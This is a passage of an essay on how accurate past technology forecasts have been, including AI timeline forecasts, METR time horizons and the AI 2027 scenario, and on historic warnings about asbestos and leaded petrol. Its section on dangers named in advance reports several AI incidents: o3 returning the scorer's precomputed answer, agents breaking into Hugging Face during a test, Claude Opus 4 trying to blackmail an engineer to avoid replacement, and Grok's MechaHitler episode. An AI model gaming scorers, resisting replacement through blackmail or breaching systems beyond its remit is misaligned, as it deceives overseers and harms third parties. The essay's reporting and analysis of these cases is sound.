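The military forecasts had other advantages. Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army, scored them, and a single experimental system in any country was enough for full marks. Kott and Perconti had already excluded statements that were too vague to assess. Some of the remaining statements contradicted one another, so they could hardly all fail. One says an electromagnetic gun will operate on a gunship, and another says there will be no electromagnetic guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. A general reading both in 1999 would have needed to know which to believe, and could not have worked that out from an average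 score for the whole collection.

The marking was harsh in one respect. When a writer said that something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a statement that it would be available. The writer could then lose marks for a claim he hadn't made, and the change removed the only information about how confident he was.

The 76% figure still has some value despite these limits, most of which Kott and Perconti acknowledge. They also point out a more serious limit. They counted only what the forecasters had mentioned, so a forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor weapons would score 100% even after missing the one that decided the next war.

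*How feasible is long range forecasting*, by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, is more pessimistic. He writes that it is difficult to learn much of value from old forecasts, because forecasters stated them too loosely and rarely said how confident they were, and the facts needed to check them are hard to find. According to Coefficient Giving, the foundation that published his review, he found many of the same faults in all three of these studies. His criticism seems right about the percentages, but the differences within each study are more informative, since the same people judged every forecast by the same rule.

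### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that foundation, wanted to know whether people who had thought carefully about technology in the past had predicted it well. He asked a small research group, Arb Research, to grade the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He summed up the results in the title of his post, *The track record of futurists seems fine*. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded other people's predictions much more harshly, and criticised both Arb's marking and Karnofsky's interpretation of it.

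Graders disagree partly because so many predictions are vague. Asimov wrote in 1964 that people would use the screen of a phone to see their callers, study documents and read passages from books. This prediction was clear enough to grade, and it was excellent. Heinlein mentioned mass space travel in passing while discussing retirement on the Moon. A grader has to decide whether that was a prediction before deciding whether it was wrong.

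Graders who agree about what happened can still score a forecaster's accuracy differently. Suppose a writer made 100 predictions, of which 35 were clearly right, 35 were clearly wrong and 30 could be read either way. A lenient grader who counts the ambiguous predictions as right will give the writer 65%, a strict one who counts them as wrong will give 35%, and one who leaves them out will give 50%.

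Assessments of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's record differ widely. According to Hinesight, a futurist's blog, Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and 3% were wrong. Karnofsky, relying on two outside analyses, rated the record between "fine" and "mediocre", which Luu considered generous. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, objects that its author would judge track records very differently than Luu does.

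Measured accuracy also depends on whose forecasts are checked. Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had predicted things somewhat like AI, had probably thought about them, and weren't famous just for having been right. Luu wanted to find out which methods of prediction worked, so he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and took those whose predictions were old enough to check. People probably get onto such a list by making bold claims, which are more likely to be wrong. Karnofsky's three are famous mainly for their novels, which reduces the opposite risk of choosing people because they were right, but doesn't eliminate it. Kott and Perconti note that the press celebrated Asimov's 1964 predictions as highly accurate in 2014, the year they described.

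I trust Luu more on whether to believe a typical famous futurist, and Karnofsky more on whether a thoughtful person can forecast technology with any success.

Neither list shows whether a given share of correct predictions is good. A writer who gets 10 out of 20 right has done brilliantly if well-informed people gave each prediction a 5% chance, but badly if they gave each one 90%. Without stated probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for Asimov or anyone else on either list.

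### Why warnings are harder to score

Forecasts can affect what happens, because people usually try to develop the forecast capabilities they want and try to prevent forecast disasters. Kott and Perconti found that at least 72 of the 81 statements they assessed concerned areas where researchers had made significant progress and were still working. Some of the statements came from an Army project on future warfare, so the forecasters may have succeeded partly because armies funded what they had described.

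President Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons is probably the best-known example. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He then described a possible world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons.

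Taken simply as a forecast, Kennedy's was badly wrong. By 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear device, though Israel is believed to have had nuclear weapons by then too. Only ten countries have ever acquired them.

But Kennedy had included the condition "unless we are successful", meaning in the negotiations over nuclear tests. People who quote him often leave it out. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces those words with an ellipsis. In another speech that year, reprinted in Carnegie Endowment (2003), Kennedy said that a test ban would help the nuclear powers deal with the further spread of nuclear arms. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty that August, and a broader treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.

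It isn't clear whether the 1963 treaty met his condition, since it still allowed underground tests and neither France nor China signed it. If the negotiations counted as a success, his forecast of what would happen without one can't be checked, and if they didn't, he was wrong. He also said only that there "may" be that many nuclear powers, without saying how likely he thought it was. He had a reason to choose alarming figures, since he would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty.

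Simply extending the past trend would have given a better forecast. Three countries had joined the United States as nuclear powers in the 18 years since 1945, or one every six years. At that rate, two more would have joined by 1975, making six. The trend's better performance doesn't show that the treaties were unnecessary. Bombs were becoming easier to build, so the rate might well have risen if governments had done nothing, and the treaties could have kept it steady.

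The forecasting consultant John Vanston writes in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often never come true, because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. This is sometimes right, but it can't be a general defence of failed forecasts, because anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen could use it. The defence needs evidence that people acted on the warning and that their action made a difference.

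A forecast that prompts people to act is easier to check when there are many similar cases and people act on only some of them. Suppose an engineer says that each of 50 dams has a 40% chance of failing within ten years. The owners of 30 dams reinforce them, and the owners of the other 20 do nothing. If eight of the 20 fail in that time, the result matches her forecast. But the owners may have reinforced the weakest dams first, in which case the 20 were safer than average and she had probably underestimated the danger.

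The problem is much bigger with nuclear weapons, because the countries that most wanted a bomb had the least reason to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. If researchers compared countries that signed with those that did not, any difference may mean that the treaty restrained its members, or just that its members had less interest in the weapons before they signed.

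### Which parts of the future people get right

Forecasts about computers and information were more accurate than the rest in all three expert studies. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies such as sensors and communications, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robots, but said they couldn't explain it from their data.

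Albright thinks experts did well on computers because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Cheaper computers let more people experiment with them, which helped keep the trend going. If he is right, the experts were extending a trend, whether or not they drew a graph. Kott and Perconti are less sure and call the reasons "far from obvious".

Experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. In Fye and colleagues' study, experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately. The predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, so adding a few years to each would not have corrected them.

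Trend extrapolation is particularly hard to apply to breakthroughs, because a technology that nobody has built has no past prices to extend. In 1934, for example, Szilard could not have predicted from any graph that fission would be discovered four years later.

Forecasters also have trouble predicting what people will want. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked back at Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and found that progress had been slower than they expected almost everywhere except in electronics. Kay wrote that some of the predicted technologies, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible but people didn't want them. Forecasters often underestimate demand too. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites computers and wireless telephones, whose success surprised even some of the people who built and sold them.

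There is much less evidence about forecasts of social effects, because the large studies concentrated on whether machines would exist. Kott and Perconti, for example, set aside their sources' predictions about how armies would fight. They do describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of 18 scenarios for mental health care written in 1981. The forecasters expected nine of them to happen by 2011 and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is mildly encouraging, but 18 scenarios from one field are limited evidence.

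A steady rate can still be very useful to someone who knows what it can predict. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year over nearly four decades. A forecaster who noticed this early could have estimated when a family would be able to afford a computer. She would have needed other evidence to predict what the family would do with it, or what might go wrong when millions of others had one too.

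## How forecasts about AI have fared

Early predictions about AI were poor. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the experts contradicted one another and agreed on a date no more than anyone else did. Many of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to interest people but too far off for most of them to check. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thought dangerous AI might be hundreds of years away, and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who considered 2025 the most likely year for human-level AI.

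Surveys average out some of this disagreement. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found 19 surveys, the first from 1972. All the combined forecasts put human-level AI after 2030, and after 2016 they moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that people who agree to answer such a survey probably already take human-level AI seriously. It is too early to check these forecasts, but many short-term forecasts about AI are now old enough to check.

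### Errors in both directions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

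| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, these results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the experts deserve much less credit than that ratio suggests. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate.

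The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favored the rules. In 2026 the institute found that benchmark results were again ahead of the median expert's forecast, this time with a new panel.

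People who expect AI to advance quickly have done better on benchmarks. Late in 2024 and early in 2025, a survey asked for forecasts of the coming year, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
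|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
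| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but they greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so last year's scores are little help in deciding whose long-term forecast to believe.

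The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified may have missed partly because the benchmark was flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI reported checking 138 of its 500 problems and finding that at least 59.4% of those, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the expected answers, might therefore score only about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions explained the result, because earlier estimates put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

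Some well-known people were far too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false. One AI researcher gave a 60% chance that a particular line of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, and none did.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, contains enough numbers to be worth grading, but it is only partly a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing, but by the time it was published, some of its authors expected the events to take longer.

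In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved in 2025 with the pace the group had predicted in its scenario. If the group had predicted that a score would rise ten points in a year and it rose five, its pace was 50%. The overall pace was about 65%. The group had predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

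The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors first averaged within each category. Averaging the 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. One of the most important measures, the length of coding task that AI can complete, was growing at 66% of the pace on the authors' published graph. However, that graph contained an error, and growth was at 104% of the pace their model implied.

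The authors later revised the overall figure to "more like 75%". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that by August 2026 they thought events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. They chose which predictions to count and graded their own work, so an outsider might reach a different number. But they published the individual results, so their assessment is much easier to challenge than a futurist's claim to have been 78% right.

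Kokotajlo also had a good record before *AI 2027*. In a 2021 blog post he predicted the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the post almost entirely right. He expected American chip export controls and AI wins against people at the board game Diplomacy to come later than they did, and he wrongly expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda. The record is impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and his post became famous partly because it turned out well.

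### Extending METR's trend

The most widely used trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

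In January 2026 METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, at 320 minutes. To extend the trend, a forecaster needs only that starting point and the time it takes horizons to double. After *t* days with a doubling time of *d* days, the forecast is

320 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes

METR gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data went. Over one year, they lead to very different forecasts:

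| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | With METR's error range for the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |

Using only the most recent data gives a forecast almost five times as high as using all of it. More data reduce the effect of chance, but older data may describe a slower period that has ended. *METR Time Horizons* notes that when METR first suggested progress had sped up in 2024, it had only six data points for that period.

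In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Forecasts based on the trend since 2019 were too slow, as they would not have reached 16 hours until October. The trend since 2024 would have reached it in April. A METR researcher who made forecasts for 2026 in January wrote a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that those for software already seemed "much too conservative".

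METR can't use the same tasks to decide between the other two forecasts, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with them. Models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, presents new measurements. They include added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make a score possible, but a forecast made with one set of tasks may look right or wrong only because the tasks have changed. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for one version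 of GPT-4 fell by 57%. To test a forecast fairly, METR would have to run the old models on the new tasks too.

Fithian (2026) found another problem with the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes without improving very much, but it must improve much more to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through the three-to-30-minute range around 2024, which could make the recent trend look too fast.

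A rough check uses only models beyond that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every 113 days and would reach about 50 hours in November 2026. Two models with wide error ranges are weak evidence, but progress seems to have stayed fast after the easy stretch.

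The doubling time also changes little when analysts allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

It is harder to say what a 50-hour horizon would mean for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal company figures to argue that benchmarks are misleading. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An estimate based on benchmarks was almost nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure. A gap of up to ten times was unsurprising, because METR's times come from skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an insider would be faster. Naam also thinks the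 gap is growing.

But requiring an 80% success rate makes AI look especially weak. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. So OpenAI's 50% horizon was probably around two hours, several times longer than its 80% horizon. A company can use an agent that fails half the time if staff can spot the failures quickly, but the 80% figure matters more if checking the work takes as long as doing it.

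Some tasks in METR's update called for judgement. AI models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her own organisation, Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Why forecasts still disagree in late 2026

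In November 2026 METR published a study that bears directly on *AI 2027*. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

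Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The economists and METR may agree that progress has sped up but disagree about whether it will keep speeding up by itself.

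The *AI 2027* group changed its forecasts within days. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches that speed-up five months later. The group's most aggressive model, from August, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

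*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts moved later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding then moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By August 2026, his median was November 2027. The group now thinks an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's earlier median for such an AI was about 2030.

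Changing a forecast this often isn't a fault if the evidence is changing too. A forecaster who gave an event 4% and then saw it happen should trust her model less, and the group did start looking for what was wrong with theirs. But the evidence that changed their forecast most was a single report, which they could read only in part. Others were less surprised, including the blogger Zvi, who writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he had already expected fast progress and still puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

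Forecasts from earlier in the year are much further apart. In a September paper, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, discussed a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In July, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, and the median forecasts were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that such an AI arrives this century.

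Different definitions explain only some of this spread. The institute asked about AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland and colleagues set a harder milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, and give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Definitions can't explain why they expect the harder milestone two decades sooner.

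### Dangers that people named in advance

Knowing when AI will reach a given level doesn't tell anyone what will go wrong with it. Some people identified dangers long before any system could cause them. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines might act too quickly for people to intervene, so people had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learned to win war games on points and then recommended a real policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

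Wiener was partly extrapolating from an existing program that had learned to beat its own programmer, Arthur Samuel, at draughts. Samuel replied in the same journal that machines could only carry out their programmers' intentions, so Wiener's warning was far from obvious to experts at the time.

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described five kinds of accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision instead of cleaning. The paper also covered harmful side effects, the difficulty of supervising work that takes a lot of time or effort to check, unsafe experiments by systems that are still learning, and bad behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

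Reward hacking has occurred much as the paper described. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, asked to write a fast program, had instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. The break-in was also a harmful side effect, far larger than the paper's example of a robot knocking over a vase. Supervision is still difficult. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that OpenAI's latest model is very good at pleasing an AI grader, which may not be what the user wanted, though this is a user's impression and not a controlled test.

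The paper gave less attention to systems that work against their testers, though it mentioned in passing that a capable system might notice a trap its designers had set and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that in an invented scenario its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to blackmail an engineer to stop him from replacing it. Nothing in the paper's list describes this behavior very well, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that AI systems with goals would tend to protect themselves. The paper also largely set aside deliberate misuse, such as criminals using AI to break into computers.

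Wiener and the 2016 paper gave good warnings, but they can't be scored as forecasts because they included no dates or probabilities. A warning that some machine will someday pursue the wrong goal could hardly turn out false. Like alarming memos found after a disaster, these warnings are also hard to judge without counting similar ones that came to nothing, including the wave of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted and the dangers described in forgotten papers.

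Some more recent predictions about danger do have scores. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI judged that all three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show much, and a company's rating measures what its models might do rather than the harm they have done.

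*AI 2027* was too reassuring in predicting that real use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The AI Futures Project wasn't sure whether to count this as a miss, because users had partly provoked Grok and the prediction excluded deliberate provocation.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts hasn't helped identify who is right about the largest dangers either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the settled questions, such as those about exam scores, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

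Paul Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems*, gave a much more urgent warning in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. Most people in AI safety expect such dangers to be a few years away. Unlike Wiener's warning, Christiano's has a date, but forecasters won't be able to calculate a Brier score for it in May without a number for "reasonable".

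## What turns a warning into action

Somebody has to spend money or give something up to prevent a danger, whether people learn of it from past accidents or from a forecast. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) cover hazards that governments were mostly slow to control, including asbestos in the first and leaded petrol in the second.

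| | Asbestos in Britain | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1898 | 1922 |
| Strong evidence of harm | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955 for lung cancer | 1960s and 1970s |
| Effective control | Tighter rules in the 1980s, a ban in 1999 | From the 1970s in the US, later in Europe |

Most of the delay in acting on asbestos came after there was strong evidence of harm, but for leaded petrol it came mostly before, because hardly anyone independent was looking for evidence.

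### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody refuted her report or acted on it. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient with damaged lungs who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers.

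Until 1930, officials could say they didn't know the danger, although a few visits to the factory would have shown it to them. That year, government inspectors published a study of 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. The true rates were probably higher, because the inspectors examined only people still well enough to work. New rules followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out insulation workers, who faced greater danger. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under the rules in 37 years.

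The companies had a financial reason to resist. In the 1950s the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to stop him from publishing. The company's profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease.

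In 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. Even a director who had foreseen that bill in 1965 might have carried on. He would probably have retired before it arrived, and if he discounted future money at 10% a year, it would have been equivalent to about £63 million in 1965. Profits at the 1965 rate, discounted the same way, would have covered that within 13 years.

Insurers in the United States and Canada had much the same evidence as governments but reacted very differently. By 1918 some were refusing to cover asbestos workers, presumably because they would have had to pay the claims themselves. Later insurers forgot the danger, and American pollution claims, many of them for asbestos, nearly brought down the Lloyd's of London insurance market in the early 1990s.

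There were also honest reasons for doubt. Asbestos prevented fires, smoking made its effect on lung cancer harder to measure, and the diseases took 10 to 40 years to appear. Suppose a factory halves its dust every 20 years and the disease takes 30 years to develop. Workers who fall ill in 1960 were exposed in 1930, when the dust was almost three times as thick. The company can truthfully say that conditions have improved since then. It can say the same in 1990 about workers exposed in 1960, without anyone having shown that the current level is safe.

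The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after most experts accepted that asbestos caused the cancer mesothelioma, would have prevented 34,000 of the country's expected 52,600 cases of disease. The exact figure deserves some caution because Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation. Substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries were using one in the 1940s.

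### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted to stop its new engine from knocking, which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound worked, but lead had been known to harm people since at least Roman times. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, takes its title from a doctor in the emperor Nero's army who had noticed the harm. Benjamin Franklin, also writing about lead, had later complained about "how long a useful truth may be known" before anyone acts on it.

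Companies had forecasts of harm as well as evidence from the past. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors about the risk. Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data but was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

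General Motors paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test leaded gasoline on animals. The bureau agreed to send its drafts to the lead additive's manufacturer for approval. In October 1924, five workers at a plant making the additive died within days of one another, and another 35 had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. The bureau published its results the day after the fifth death and reported no danger to the public.

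At a government conference in May 1925, companies argued that leaded petrol was essential to progress and that nobody had shown that it harmed the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Another adviser, Emery Hayhurst, answered that 27 months of sales would already have revealed any problem. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, and a week earlier he had privately told the Public Health Service that he was worried about the health risks.

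The two sides disagreed mainly about who had to prove what. Suppose the evidence leaves a 50% chance that a fuel is harmful, and nobody will know more for 40 years. Companies can sell the fuel during that time if the public has to prove it is dangerous, but not if the companies have to prove it is safe. A more accurate forecast wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both rules start from the same probability.

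The companies won, and for decades almost all the research came from industry or from scientists it paid. Better knowledge would have helped in this case, but the rule agreed in 1925 gave companies little reason to look for it. They also had an alternative additive, alcohol, but it was likely to be much less profitable. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes such delays to scientists as well as vested interests, because many scientists wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

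Independent researchers showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. But the US also phased out leaded petrol for a commercial reason, since new cars needed catalytic converters to clean their exhaust and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that regulators added health grounds to their case for the rules in case somebody invented a converter without platinum, and that industry challenged the rules in court and lost. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that national surveys from 1976 onwards found that Americans' blood lead fell closely in line with the use of leaded petrol.

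European law at first limited how strictly governments could regulate lead in petrol. IEEP (2022), a European policy institute, describes a 1978 directive that capped lead at 0.40 grams per litre but barred member states from setting a limit below 0.15. Countries did not have to make unleaded petrol available until October 1989. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) reports that New Zealand took more than two decades to remove lead, even though its own researchers had found that it harmed children's thinking and behaviour.

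### Warnings that proved wrong

Asbestos and lead were both dangerous, and anyone who studies only warnings that proved right will conclude that governments should heed warnings. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap in its first volume. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a harmless activity. They found 88 and accepted only four:

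- In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return, and it did not.
- In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but the epidemic never came.
- In 1977 it required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which scientists wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- For years it was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

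About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. For another third, scientists still didn't know whether the risk was real. The remainder included scares that no government had acted on and precautions that reduced one risk but increased another.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their definition makes false alarms hard to find. A case counts only if a government regulated the activity and scientists were later highly confident that it did not pose the suspected risk. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a warning was mistaken, just as the 1925 conference put it on anyone who said lead was dangerous. If half of the undecided cases proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to about 19.

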